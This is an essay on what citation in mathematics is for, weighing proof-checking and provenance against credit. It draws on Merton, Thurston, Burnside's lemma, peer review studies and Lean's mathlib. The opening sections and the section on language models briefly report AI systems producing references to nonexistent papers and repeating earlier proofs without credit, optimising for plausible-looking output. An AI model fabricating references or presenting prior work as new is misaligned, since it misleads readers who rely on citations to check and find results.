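# What citation in mathematics is for: tracing results or assigning credit, and what AI claims about the literature show

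## What a citation does in a mathematical paper

A citation is a mention in a paper of an earlier work, usually with enough detail for a reader to find it. Mathematicians cite much as other scholars do, with a few words in the text pointing to an entry in a list at the end that gives the author, title, journal or publisher, and year. The purpose of citation is less clear. On one view, it helps mathematicians check proofs and find what others have already proved. On another, it mostly settles who gets credit, because a theorem's truth doesn't depend on whose name is attached to it.

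Since 2025, AI systems have provided new examples for arguments about citation. They write correct proofs that repeat earlier work without citing it, and they produce references to papers that do not exist. In October 2025, OpenAI's model GPT-5 was announced to have solved ten open problems, but their solutions were already in print. To judge what went wrong in such cases, and how badly, we first have to distinguish the purposes a citation serves.

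### Five citations in one proof

The paragraph below is invented, including the names and the theorem. A graph here is a set of points (vertices) and lines (edges) between some pairs of them, and "tame" stands for a technical condition whose details don't matter.

> Lindqvist (1961) asked whether every tame graph with $n$ vertices contains at least $\sqrt{n}$ vertices, no two of which share an edge. We show that it does. Let $G$ be a tame graph with $n \geq 4$ vertices. By Theorem 4.2 of Okafor (1987), $G$ has at most $n^{3/2}/4$ edges. We now use the deletion method of Marchetti (1974). Keep each vertex independently with probability $2/\sqrt{n}$. On average, $2\sqrt{n}$ vertices survive, with at most $\sqrt{n}$ edges between them. Remove one end of each surviving edge. On average, at least $\sqrt{n}$ vertices remain, and no two of them share an edge, so some choice leaves at least that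 many. Haddad and Roy (2009) study a similar question for directed graphs. After finishing this paper, we learned that Petrov (1979) had already proved the theorem by induction on $n$.

The proof relies on Okafor for the fact that tame graphs have few edges, which the paragraph itself doesn't prove. If tame graphs could have twice as many edges, there might be as many surviving edges as surviving vertices, and the argument as written would guarantee nothing. This is a dependency citation, meaning that the proof fails if the cited result is false or absent.

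The proof would still stand without any of the other four citations. The method comes from Marchetti, but the paragraph carries it out in full, so a reader can check it without opening Marchetti's paper. Lindqvist posed the problem, and Haddad and Roy did related work. Petrov has priority, which means being the first to prove or publish a result. Most mathematicians would therefore give Petrov most of the credit, the recognition that counts towards reputation, posts and prizes.

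Inside each citation there are two further parts that are easy to run together. "Theorem 4.2", with the year and the entry at the end of the paper, is the locating reference, the part that tells a reader where to look. "Okafor" is the attribution, the part that tells a reader whose result it is. Usually the same few words do both jobs, but they can come apart. An entry on Erdős Problems, a website that the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs, has a real example. Problem 882 asks how large a set of whole numbers up to $n$ can be if, among the sums one can form from its members, no two different sums divide each other. Paul Erdős, who had posed the problem with András Sárközy, reported in a paper that came out in 1998, after his death, that Sándor had proved a set of about $\log_2 n$ numbers possible, and gave no reference. That is an attribution with no locating reference. (The entry does record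 the set in question, so a determined reader could try to rebuild the proof.)

The reverse happens whenever an author cites a textbook for a theorem that the textbook's author did not discover. This is common. According to *Citation Statistics* (2009), a report by Adler, Ewing and Taylor, nearly 30% of the more than 3 million citations in the Math Reviews database go to books. They borrow the sociologist Susan Cozzens's distinction between "reward" citations, which acknowledge an intellectual debt, and "rhetorical" ones, which may point to a paper that explains a result, "perhaps not a result of the cited author at all". They agree with Cozzens that most citations are rhetorical, and describe these as merely a way to carry on a scientific conversation. That seems too dismissive for mathematics, because a textbook citation may not credit the discoverer and still direct readers to the only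 place where they can check a step of the proof.

Provenance is the record of where a result came from and which earlier results it rests on. No single citation contains this record. To trace the provenance of the theorem about tame graphs, a reader would go to Okafor's paper, then to the results Okafor used, and so on. The reader would also want to know that Lindqvist posed the question and Marchetti devised the method.

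Real citations are harder to sort than invented ones. *Measuring the evaluation and impact of scientific works and their authors* (2013) observes that a paper cited in the introduction may be the source of the problem or just one item in a general list, while a paper cited in the main body normally contributes some of its content to the argument. Asking authors why they cited a paper only partly helps. In a study by Willett, described in the review *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), authors' own reasons for citing agreed only to a limited extent with the judgements of independent readers. The review also describes interviews in which Harwood found eleven functions of citation among twelve computer scientists and sociologists, so we shouldn't treat the five above as a complete list.

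One advantage of mathematics is that a reader can often test whether an argument depends on a citation without knowing anyone's motives. Samsonau (2026), in *sciwrite-lint*, a paper about software for checking references in the sciences generally, proposes that a citation is justified if and only if removing it would weaken the argument. Of the five citations above, only Okafor's passes this test when it is applied strictly to a proof. Samsonau's own scoring is less strict, giving a weight of 1.0 to a citation that serves as evidence, 0.5 to one that credits the origin of an idea, and 0.2 to one that only gives context. These weights are a proposal rather than a finding, but they show that a citation can be worth having even if the argument doesn't depend on it.

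### Why mathematicians cite, and why they cite so little

In the traditional theory, which goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton, a citation records knowledge passing from one work to another. Research on what authors do has found many other reasons for citing, and *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) notes that the range of reasons is broader in some disciplines than in others. In mathematics the range appears to be relatively narrow.

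Smolinsky, Sage and colleagues (2020) take this view in *Citations versus expert opinions*, which mainly tests whether citation counts pick out the same mathematics articles as expert reviewers do. (Mostly they do not. Of 734 articles that editors had singled out as especially important, 122 were also among the roughly 1% most cited.) The researchers chose mathematics partly because they thought its citations were easier to interpret. Mathematicians prove a theorem by deduction from earlier results, and commonly cite only the articles that contain the lesser-known theorems they used. They use famous theorems without giving a reference. Refuting other people's results, which accounts for many citations in other fields, is a small part of the mathematical literature.

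Smolinsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with a conversation between a chemist, Darl McDaniel, and his mathematician son Andrew. Andrew compared a mathematical argument to a chain, each step securely linked to the next. His father compared an argument in chemistry to a bundle of straw, whose strength depends on the number and thickness of its straws. A chemistry paper should therefore need a longer reference list, because each further experiment that agrees with its claim makes the claim more credible, whereas a second proof of Okafor's bound would add little to one that everybody had checked.

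Dai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Literary runaway*, counted references per article in thirty fields. Mathematics averaged 16.1 in 2003 and 25.1 in 2019, when it was the lowest of the thirty. Over the same period the average across all the fields rose from 29 to 45, and management reached 70.7. The evidence for why mathematics has fewer references is weaker. Ghaffari and Wilson (2023), in *A model for reference list length of scholarly articles*, give the same explanation as Smolinsky and colleagues, that mathematicians write tersely and mostly cite what they directly build on. They contrast this with economics, where they say reviewers will often reject a paper for not discussing loosely related work. But Ghaffari and Wilson offer this as their own experience, and neither group surveyed mathematicians about it.

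Smolinsky and colleagues think that, apart from citing the theorems they use, mathematicians cite primarily to persuade readers that their problems and results are interesting, deep and significant. Of the fifteen motives for citing that Eugene Garfield, the founder of citation indexing, listed in 1962, they mark nine as relevant to mathematics. Some of the nine are plainly about credit, such as homage to pioneers, credit for related work and disputes over priority. Others are about finding things, such as background reading and leads to work that is poorly indexed or uncited. They mark "substantiating claims" as not relevant, which is odd given their own remark that mathematicians cite the theorems they use. Perhaps they took it to mean adding weight to a claim that already has some support. Garfield's list has no entry for a citation that supplies a missing step of a deduction, so a reader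 who relied on the table alone would badly underrate that use.

Because mathematicians habitually leave out references for famous theorems, a reference list is already an incomplete record of provenance, and mathematics manages well enough with many of its dependencies uncited. *Citation Statistics* also mentions the "obliteration" effect, in which later authors absorb a notable result into their own work and others then cite them instead. Someone who thinks that citations only assign credit can fairly point to both practices. The obvious reply is that authors leave out exactly the references their readers can do without, and still cite lesser-known theorems.

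### Erdős problems, language models and formal proofs

Many of the recent AI cases involve problems posed by Erdős (1913–1996). An "Erdős problem" now means one of the more than 1,200 that Bloom has listed on his site since 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), some never attracted much attention and proved easy to solve, while others became central to whole subfields.

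Bloom's database gives each problem a page with the statement, a status such as "open" or "proved", and a summary of known results with references. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted 1,217 problems there in September 2026, of which 652 were unsolved. Each open problem carries a disclaimer that the label reflects Bloom's current belief and that there may be literature he does not know of. Bloom wrote on the Lean Zulip (2026), a discussion forum, that the status is only ever a summary, and sometimes a somewhat arbitrary one.

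A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text piece by piece. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes such systems as optimising for the appearance of a satisfactory output rather than for the property that the output is supposed to indicate. A reference they produce can therefore look right even if a reader who follows it would not find the cited result.

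An ordinary mathematical paper can use a theorem by citing it. A formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, has to contain the theorem's proof or take it from a library that does. According to Epoch AI, an OpenAI model's resolution of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, primarily because the argument needed a deep result that the paper could cite but nobody had yet formalised.

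### The two theses

The strong credit thesis is that mathematics would lose only the allocation of credit if all citations were removed. The provenance thesis is that removing them would also damage checking, finding, or both. Checking means establishing that a proof is correct. Finding means locating a result one needs, or learning that somebody has already proved what one was about to attempt.

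If we remove the mentions from the invented proof but keep the mathematics, the reader sees only the sentence "$G$ has at most $n^{3/2}/4$ edges". A defender of the strong credit thesis has to say that only Okafor's credit is lost, because a specialist will know the bound, prove it, or search for it by its statement. A defender of the provenance thesis will answer that the reader can no longer tell a known theorem from a mistake. Deleting the sentence about Petrov does a different kind of harm, if it does any. The proof is as easy to check as before, but readers will think the theorem is new, and someone who could have used the proof by induction may never hear of it. The harm to checking proofs and the harm to finding results therefore need separate arguments.

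The strong credit thesis is a claim about every citation, so a single kind whose loss hurts checking or finding is enough to refute it. The dispute continues because one can still make a more modest claim, that only the locating reference helps readers check or find results and the name only assigns credit. Someone who rejects the strong thesis because of the citation of Okafor's Theorem 4.2 can still ask what purpose the name "Okafor" serves in it.

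"Provenance" can also refer to who or what wrote a paper. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the word this way when it says that a paper's provenance need make no difference to what the paper offers as mathematics. It compares two identical papers, one written without AI and the other entirely generated by it. Their reference lists are also identical, so the comparison doesn't address whether it matters which earlier results a paper names. The claim is therefore different from the strong credit thesis, though the two sound similar.

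Mathematicians' own statements about citation tend to mix tracing results with assigning credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group drew up after a conference at Leiden University, asks authors for precise and complete references because these make reviewing easier, and separately asks them to find and credit the sources that made a new result possible. One of the values it lists for the discipline is that results have specific authors who "take credit for their discovery and assume responsibility for their correctness". This describes what mathematicians want and doesn't show that citations deliver it, but it suggests one way a name could help with checking: somebody has vouched for the result and can answer questions about it. Tao points out that the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's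 reputation or diligence, so this use of the name should shrink wherever computers do the checking, though most published theorems have not been formally verified yet.

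## The argument that attribution only assigns credit

Nearly every mathematician would agree that a theorem isn't true because a particular person proved it. The case for the strong credit thesis builds on this, and we can set it out in three premises:

1. Whether a proof is correct depends on its steps, not on who found them.
2. A competent reader can check the steps.
3. An attribution tells the reader only who found something.

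The conclusion is that attribution adds nothing to mathematical knowledge, which here must mean knowing which theorems are true and why. Someone who learns that Petrov proved a theorem in 1979 has learned something, but a defender of the argument will call it a fact about mathematicians rather than about mathematics.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish the strong credit thesis, which is about whole citations. The thesis follows only if we also assume that a citation contains nothing but an attribution. The sociologists who described citation as a kind of payment did not assume this.

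### Paying a debt and persuading a reader

Merton argued in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that scientists care about priority because of the odd way they come to own their results. A scientist establishes ownership by publishing, which means giving the result away to anyone who wants to use it. In return, the people who use it acknowledge whose it is. This recognition by peers is the basic reward, and jobs, money and research facilities derive from it. Its highest form is having an entire era named after you, as with Newton. The Nobel Prize ranks some way below that, followed by thousands of named theorems, laws and constants, and then by medals and memberships of learned societies. The most common form is a citation, which Merton called a "pellet of peer recognition". On this account, an author who uses a result without citing it is stealing, whether or not the result is true.

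This arrangement had to be invented. Merton describes how Henry Oldenburg, who edited the Royal Society's *Transactions* in the seventeenth century, persuaded scientists to give up secrecy by guaranteeing that they would be honored as the owners of whatever they disclosed.

Even Merton, who gave credit so large a role, did not think it was the only purpose of references. In the same essay he says that they also direct readers to an author's sources, where readers can assess the claims and perhaps find material the author did not use. Kaplan (1965), in *The norms of citation behavior*, had already made a similar distinction between the technical functions of a citation for the writer and the reader and its "more sociological functions", such as acknowledging intellectual debts and conferring recognition. He derived the rule for citing from what Merton called the "communism" of science, meaning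 that findings belong to the community, so a member who uses another's work should say whose it was. But he thought that little was known about the norms authors followed in practice, and even less about the norms for acknowledging debts.

A rival account, named after G. Nigel Gilbert's article *Referencing as Persuasion* (1977), holds that authors cite to persuade. According to Safón, Docampo and Cram's summary of Gilbert in *Screening articles by citation reputation* (2025), authors use references to show that they have dealt with a recognised problem and found something new. They cite important, correct work and avoid trivial or irrelevant work because citing it could lose them their readers' respect. Smolinsky and colleagues add that citing authors are not anonymous and so may choose references out of self-interest. Citing to persuade is older than Oldenburg's bargain. According to the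 review *Citation Analysis*, the practice of citing other sources to give a scientific text more evidential weight dates from the late sixteenth century.

The two accounts often predict the same citation, since the work an author owes most to may also be the work readers respect most. They differ when the author's real source is obscure. Suppose the mathematician who proved the result about tame graphs learned the deletion method from a student's lecture notes, and only later found it in Marchetti's paper. On the debt view, the mathematician owes the student a citation even if no reader has heard of the student. On the persuasion view, the mathematician has a reason to cite Marchetti, whose name readers will recognise, and little reason to mention the student.

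Some evidence about citing in general fits the persuasion view better. Samsonau cites Larivière and Gingras (2010), who compared identical papers published in two journals. The copy in the journal with the higher impact factor received, on average, twice as many citations. However, more people may have read the copy in the better-known journal, and citing that copy would then be an honest record of where they found the ideas. The study doesn't settle the citing authors' motives, but it shows that the credit a paper receives depends on more than its content.

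The three-premise argument doesn't depend much on which account is right, because a citation can't make a false step true, whether it acknowledges an intellectual debt or impresses a reader.

### Credit for theorems

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston responded to an article in which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn discussed credit for theorems as a common currency among mathematicians. Thurston agreed that mathematicians treat it that way, but thought this was bad for mathematics. He thought mathematicians produce human understanding, of which theorems are only a part, and that a community that gives credit for theorems will undervalue the rest. He compared mathematics with soccer, in which one or two players may score all the goals but nobody thinks the other players' efforts are wasted. A group of mathematicians can often tell which theorems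 are about to be proved, but it is much harder to predict who will prove them.

Thurston had a painful example from his own career. As a young man he proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, and within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the subject and graduate students had stopped entering it. People told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Thurston didn't believe it had run out of interesting questions. He blamed the reward system and his own papers, which were hard to learn from. He had assumed that people wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand things for themselves and to get credit for theorems. He believed that important developments in neighbouring areas would have come much sooner if people had stayed.

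If Thurston is right, attribution affects which problems people work on, and so which theorems get proved, even if it only assigns credit. A defender of the credit thesis can accept this, because the thesis is about whether citations help people check and find results, not about what makes people produce them.

Thurston's essay is still one man's account. *As Thurston Says*, a paper by Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, criticises the habit of drawing general conclusions from isolated quotations by famous mathematicians, and uses Thurston's essay as an example. Other authors have cited the essay hundreds of times, although mathematicians' opinions about their own practice vary and change. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn granted that Thurston had identified real weaknesses in the social side of mathematics, but complained that he had steered the discussion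 away from what they saw as the key issues, such as whether mathematicians are honest in their published papers about what they have proved.

### Counterfeit citations

If citations assign credit, we should expect people to manipulate them, at least where someone counts and rewards them. Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science citation database, gave this risk as its reason for leaving mathematics out of its annual list of highly cited researchers in 2023. It explained that mathematics is divided into many specialties with few people in each, and that average rates of publication and citation are low. A small increase in these rates can therefore distort the picture of the whole field, which makes mathematics "more vulnerable to strategies to optimize status and rewards through publication and citation manipulation".

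Clarivate described a vulnerability without accusing anyone or estimating how much manipulation there was. Safón and colleagues go somewhat further, citing a report by Catanzaro (2024) that cliques of authors appeared to be producing low-quality papers and citing them to raise their own and their universities' rankings. Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list* (2025) describes the earlier concern as the dominance of researchers in one sub-area, which we would expect if a small group can distort the figures, intentionally or not. According to Podlubny's *Clarivate returned Mathematics to the list of Highly Cited Researchers (HCR), but…*, Clarivate restored the category in November 2025, with 60 names.

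Safón and colleagues tried to separate how often people cite a mathematician from who is doing the citing. They took 960 journals in mathematics and statistics, and gave each citation a weight

$$w = p_{\text{institution}} \times p_{\text{journal}},$$

where the two factors are the prestige of the institution behind the citing paper and the prestige of the journal it appeared in. Institutions score between 1 and 8, based on seven international rankings. Every journal starts with a score of 1. The method then recalculates each journal's score from the weighted citations its papers receive, rescales the scores to lie between 0.05 and 10, and repeats the calculation until they stop changing, which takes about thirty rounds. By the end, a citation can weigh as much as 80 or as little as 0.05.

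They applied this to two groups, highly cited researchers and mathematicians whose influence their peers acknowledge. The second group had fewer citations in total but dominated the top tier of the weighted scores. We should be careful about reading this as proof of manipulation, because prestige enters the score by design. Mathematicians whom their peers admire are probably cited more often by people at prestigious universities, so they might have come out ahead even if everybody had cited honestly. The result does show that a researcher can collect many citations in mathematics without the kind of recognition they are supposed to represent. This agrees with the earlier finding by Smolinsky and colleagues that the papers experts select are mostly different from the highly cited ones.

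The manipulation is good evidence that citations bring status, since people would otherwise have little reason to do it, but it is weak evidence that citations serve no other purpose. A clique that wants to inflate its counts needs places where an extra reference will go unnoticed, and the list of related work in an introduction is ideal. Putting such a reference in the middle of a proof would be riskier, because a reader who looks up the cited paper expects to find the missing step there.

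### Theorems with the wrong name

Attaching a name to a theorem is attribution in its most durable form, and mathematicians sometimes attach the wrong one. Burnside's lemma is a well-documented case. It counts patterns when some of them are really the same. Suppose we colour each corner of a square black or white. There are 16 ways to do this, but some differ only by a rotation. The lemma states that the number of genuinely different colourings is the average, over all the rotations, of the number of colourings that each rotation leaves unchanged. Leaving the square alone preserves all 16 colourings, a quarter turn in either direction preserves 2, and a half turn preserves 4, so the answer is

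$$\frac{16+2+4+2}{4} = 6.$$

William Burnside proved the lemma in an 1897 book, where he attributed it to Georg Frobenius, who had published it ten years earlier. Augustin-Louis Cauchy had known a version of it in 1845. Peter Neumann set out this history in a 1979 article, *A Lemma That Is Not Burnside's*.

The mistake has done little harm to anyone besides Frobenius and Cauchy, who were already famous. It hasn't made the result harder to check, because the proof is short and appears in textbooks, and the square has six colourings whatever the result is called. It has done little to make the result harder to find, because a reader who trusted the wrong name and opened Burnside's book would find a proof there, along with a pointer to Frobenius. Some mathematicians now call the result the Cauchy–Frobenius lemma or the orbit-counting theorem, so a person who searches for one name may miss work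 that uses another. But this problem comes from having several names in use, and correcting the attribution made it slightly worse.

A misnaming from Merton's own work shows even more clearly how a bad attribution can be a good locating reference. He named the tendency of famous scientists to receive more than their share of credit the "Matthew effect", after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving to those who already have. His colleague David Sills objected that Mark had the words first, that Matthew almost certainly did not write the gospel named after him, and that the words belong to Christ in any case. Sills may have been right on every count, but a reader can still open Matthew at 25:29 and find the verse. (Merton also came to think that Harriet Zuckerman should have been a co-author of his first paper on the effect, because he had relied so heavily on her interviews with Nobel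 laureates. So the paper about misallocated credit had misallocated some.)

Misplaced credit does sometimes affect readers. Merton quotes the biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby, who published two joint papers in the same issue of a journal, one describing a method and the other applying it, and alternated the order of their names. Other scientists cited the method paper, with the lesser-known Hubby as senior author, about 310 times, and the application, with Lewontin as senior author, about 525 times. Nearly every citation of the method paper came with a citation of the application, so at least 200 citations must have sent readers to the application without the method. Few of those readers can have had trouble finding the method for long, since both papers were in the same issue.

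The harm could be much larger when it affects people's careers. Thurston noticed that mathematicians who win recognition for a theorem usually become much more productive afterwards, partly because they gain confidence and partly because others take them more seriously. He also thought that a breakthrough tends to bring a new way of thinking, which the person can use again. If the wrong person gets the recognition, mathematics may lose work that the overlooked one would have gone on to do. This loss would be hard to estimate, and Burnside's lemma provides no evidence about it. It is compatible with the credit thesis, though, because it comes from misplaced credit.

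### Which premises survive

The premise that correctness depends on the steps holds even though mathematicians pay attention to names. When an unknown author and a famous one both claim to have proved something difficult, most people will start by believing the famous one. But the names affect when people believe a proof, and those people can be badly wrong. Merton tells a story about the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, whose student S. K. Roy had conducted important experiments on improving strains of rice. Haldane thought Roy deserved about 95% of the credit, but expected others to reason that Roy had no doctorate, and so "either the research is no good, or I did it". Anyone who judged Roy's research this way would have learned nothing about whether it was correct.

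The claim that a competent reader can check the steps is much weaker. Thurston's experience suggests that a reader's ability to check a proof depends on their field, and that checking can take a long time. When he presented his proof of the geometrization theorem for a class of three-dimensional spaces, he could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture before they would begin to follow. For other parts, the reverse was true. Participants in seminars that worked through his notes reported spending three weeks on the details of a single section. Still, these readers could eventually follow the proof because they had an argument to work through.

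The premise is hard to defend when a step is itself a cited theorem, as Okafor's bound is in the proof about tame graphs, because the reader has nothing to check at that step. The reader also can't safely assume that someone else has checked it. Thurston learned as a graduate student that mathematicians could quote a theorem without having read the full paper they cited for it, and that some published theorems were generally known to be false.

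A defender could reply that the reader can check the steps once they have the cited proofs as well. That seems right, but the reader has to find those proofs. A specialist may manage without a reference, but other readers will need one. So for most readers, the repaired premise relies on part of the citation, which is inconsistent with the strong credit thesis.

The remaining premise, about what an attribution tells us, holds for the name "Okafor" as a statement of who found the bound, but not for the locating reference, which isn't there to praise anybody. But readers can sometimes use a name to locate a result too. Thurston reports that in the geometric fields he knew, many accepted facts had no known written source. When he doubted one, he asked people, and they explained the proof or referred him to somebody else or to something in print. In such a field it helps a good deal to know whose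 idea something was, because that is the person to ask. Similarly, the name "Sándor" was the only lead that Erdős's paper gave to the source of the construction in Problem 882. Thurston thought that some other fields, perhaps the more algebraic ones, relied more on written documents, and a bare name should matter less there.

The argument survives only in a weaker form: names assign credit, while references that locate a result may do more. Even this holds only to the extent that a name does nothing but identify the discoverer. The weaker claim is compatible with nearly everything Merton, Kaplan and Thurston say. It also fits the case of Burnside's lemma, which students still use correctly to count coloured squares although it has been misattributed for generations.

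## Cited theorems as steps in a proof

In the invented proof about tame graphs, the bound of $n^{3/2}/4$ on the number of edges is supported by a citation instead of an argument. A reader who accepts the bound has to believe that Okafor's paper contains a Theorem 4.2, that the theorem states this bound, that its conditions hold for the graph $G$, and that its proof is correct. A specialist with the paper open could check the first three in minutes. Checking the proof could take weeks, and most readers won't try. They accept the bound because a named source proves it.

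A theorem's conditions are easy to overlook. Suppose Okafor's Theorem 4.2 covered only connected tame graphs. It would still be true and easy to find, but the proof couldn't use it for a disconnected tame graph.

### Taking a theorem on trust

Philosophers use the word testimony for cases where we believe something because somebody has told us. John Hardwig argued in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) that researchers depend on testimony even in fields where claims are supposed to rest on evidence and argument, because one person can't check everything they rely on. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, asked how far this applies to mathematicians. They knew a substantial number who want to understand every proof that their own papers depend on, and who will even prove classical results again for themselves. One set theorist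 teaches his graduate students to read a theorem, cover its proof, and try to prove it themselves. But many others use published results without following the proofs, often because they lack the background to do so.

Mathematicians sometimes have little choice but to cite a theorem without checking its proof. Geist and colleagues quote the mathematician Thomas Hales on a theorem by Frederick Almgren whose preprint is 1,728 pages long. Hales thought he would be very fortunate to work through the proof in a year, and wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were reason enough to cite it. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) describes a division of labour as unavoidable for many mathematicians, although they could in principle work through every step of every proof they use.

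A mathematician who cites a result without checking it relies on that paper's referees, on the referees of the papers it cites, and so on. Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 journal editors, of whom 13 replied. Six thought a referee should check all the proofs in detail, and five thought some would do. On average, the editors estimated that 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. (The same study found that referees agreed more often in mathematics and theoretical computer science than in two other fields, but later work by Löwe concluded that data of this kind can't show whether mathematics is exceptional.)

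Thirteen editors' impressions are thin evidence, but *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen 2024) gives a similar picture from interviews with 87 editors of mathematics journals. They said referees rarely read a paper line by line, and instead look for the places where the difficulty must lie. One admitted believing the second part of a 34-page paper because it was plausible. The editors nevertheless trusted published papers more than preprints, and some journals refuse a paper that relies on a result no journal has accepted yet. So a reference to a published proof gives readers some evidence that the result is true, even if they never read the proof.

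Many mathematicians want more than one person to vouch for a result. Andersen and colleagues defend this attitude in *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020). They argue that experts check the same proof in different ways, so each one who finds no error makes a serious error less likely. If three experts each had an even chance of missing a particular mistake, independently of one another, all three would miss it one time in eight.

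New results may enter reference works before many people have looked at them. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that Wolfram MathWorld, an online mathematical encyclopedia, has added results from a volume of proofs by OpenAI's systems to eleven of its entries. Yet one chapter had only one human assessment, which reported no confirmed error and rated the main theorem very likely correct. A mathematician who follows the practice Andersen and colleagues describe would want to know which chapter a result came from before building on it.

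In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), the philosopher Kenny Easwaran introduced the idea of a transferable proof. A proof is transferable if a suitable expert could become convinced of the theorem just by considering the steps, without having to trust the author. The proof about tame graphs isn't transferable as it appears on the page, because the sentence stating Okafor's bound wouldn't convince anyone that it holds. It becomes transferable once the reader also has Okafor's proof. Most readers will take the bound on trust, but anyone who doesn't want to can follow the reference to find out why it holds.

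*Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* describes "folk theorems", which mathematicians widely use and accept although the literature has no clear source for them. Publishing a proof of one can be unrewarding, because referees may reject the paper as unoriginal even though they can't cite an earlier proof. The custom of rewarding priority therefore discourages people from writing down these missing proofs, which makes checking harder.

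### Twenty citations, one of them false

Suppose a proof uses 20 cited results, each of which is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a count of real errors. The probability that all 20 are correct is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

If a proof cites 20 theorems, and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, there is about an 18% chance that at least one is false. With 69 such citations, an error would be slightly more likely than not. If more careful checking raised the figure for each theorem to 99.9%, the chance of an error among the 20 would fall to about 2%.

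Even without assuming independence, the probability that all 20 are correct must be between 0.80 and 0.99. The lower bound holds because 20 risks of 1% can't add up to more than 20%. The probability would be higher than under independence if errors tended to occur together, perhaps because several of the cited papers rely on the same lemma.

An author's name can reasonably affect these estimates. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that some mathematicians have a reputation for sloppy papers, and that referees trust even strong authors mainly in the areas they know. If one of the 20 results came from an author whose theorems were correct only 95% of the time, the overall probability would fall from 0.82 to 0.78. Attribution is useful here for a reason unrelated to credit, but only to readers who don't check the proof themselves.

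Suppose somebody finds that the seventh cited result is false. According to the paper, this result supplies Lemma 3, and the main theorem follows from Lemmas 2 and 3. Of the three later papers that cite it, paper A uses the main theorem in a proof, paper C uses only Lemma 2, and paper D mentions the theorem in its introduction as related work. Paper B doesn't cite the original paper but relies on a theorem from paper A.

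Someone who follows the recorded dependencies can go from the false result to Lemma 3, then to the main theorem, to paper A and finally to paper B. Papers C and D need no repair. Paper B's reference list does not reveal the problem, since it includes neither the false result nor the original paper. If the record showed only which papers cite which, C and D would come under suspicion too. If nobody had recorded anything, someone would have to search the literature for proofs that seemed to use the false result to find the affected ones.

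The search identifies results that need rechecking, and some of them will turn out to be fine. In the tame graph proof, suppose Okafor's bound was wrong and the correct one was $n^{3/2}/2$, twice as large. If we keep each vertex with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$, then on average $\sqrt{n}$ vertices survive, with at most $\sqrt{n}/2$ edges between them. Removing one end of each edge leaves at least $\sqrt{n}/2$ vertices, so the method still works but guarantees only half as many vertices as before. A later paper that needed the full $\sqrt{n}$ would have a gap in its proof, while one whose proof works with any fixed fraction of $\sqrt{n}$ would be unaffected.

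Even the first of these papers could be saved. Petrov proved the same theorem in 1979, eight years before Okafor's paper, and so can't have taken the bound from it. Now that the proof has failed, readers can use the citation of Petrov, which seemed only to acknowledge priority, to find another one.

### How errors spread and come to light

In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), Vladimir Voevodsky described an error in his own work. In the early 1990s he wrote a paper on "presheaves with transfers", which he and others used to build the theory of motivic cohomology, a part of algebraic geometry. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work, but nobody noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky discovered the mistake in 1999–2000, while he was lecturing at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton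 and Pierre Deligne was taking notes and checking every step. He couldn't save the lemma as stated, but he proved a weaker one that was enough for all the applications.

Voevodsky thought that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. This is a good reason not to give much weight to an author's name when judging whether a cited result is true. An author with an excellent record probably makes fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may go unnoticed for longer.

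Another of Voevodsky's errors took longer to settle. According to Nautilus, the mathematician Carlos Simpson published a paper in 1998 indicating that a 1990 result by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov might be wrong. Voevodsky remained convinced that it was right until the autumn of 2013, when he confirmed the error. In the meantime, anyone who followed a citation back to the 1990 paper would have found a published theorem by two respected authors. To learn of the doubt, they would have had to search for later papers that discussed the theorem, which was possible because Simpson had cited it.

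Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that people typically find mistakes when they try to use a result or prove it another way, and that authors often find their own. One described a doctoral student who was explaining his new result at the blackboard when his supervisor saw that it couldn't be true. The student had checked all his own calculations but relied on a published paper that contained a mistake. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) reports an error in a refereed journal that led at least one other author into further errors.

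Formalising proofs so that a computer can check them also uncovers mistakes. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) describes how Sébastien Gouëzel found an error when he tried to formalise a theorem by Vladimir Shchur. Repairing it took a nontrivial argument. The team that formalised the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, corrected hundreds of small errors. Citation spreads errors because people use results they haven't checked, but using those results also brings many errors to light. Citations then help people trace what else the errors affected.

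### Dependencies that a machine records

In Lean, every definition and theorem has its own label. The theorem that $n + m = m + n$ for whole numbers is called `Nat.add_comm`, and a proof can use it by giving that label. The compiler, the program that checks the proof, looks up the theorem and records that the proof uses it. The label describes the mathematics without naming the mathematician, and the check doesn't depend on knowing who proved anything in the library.

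Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, extracted these records from mathlib, the largest mathematical library for Lean. In February 2026 it contained 308,129 definitions, theorems and similar items, with 8.4 million dependencies between them. Tracing the consequences of a false result in a library like this is nearly automatic. If someone changes a theorem in a way that breaks later proofs, the compiler rejects those proofs and shows where they fail.

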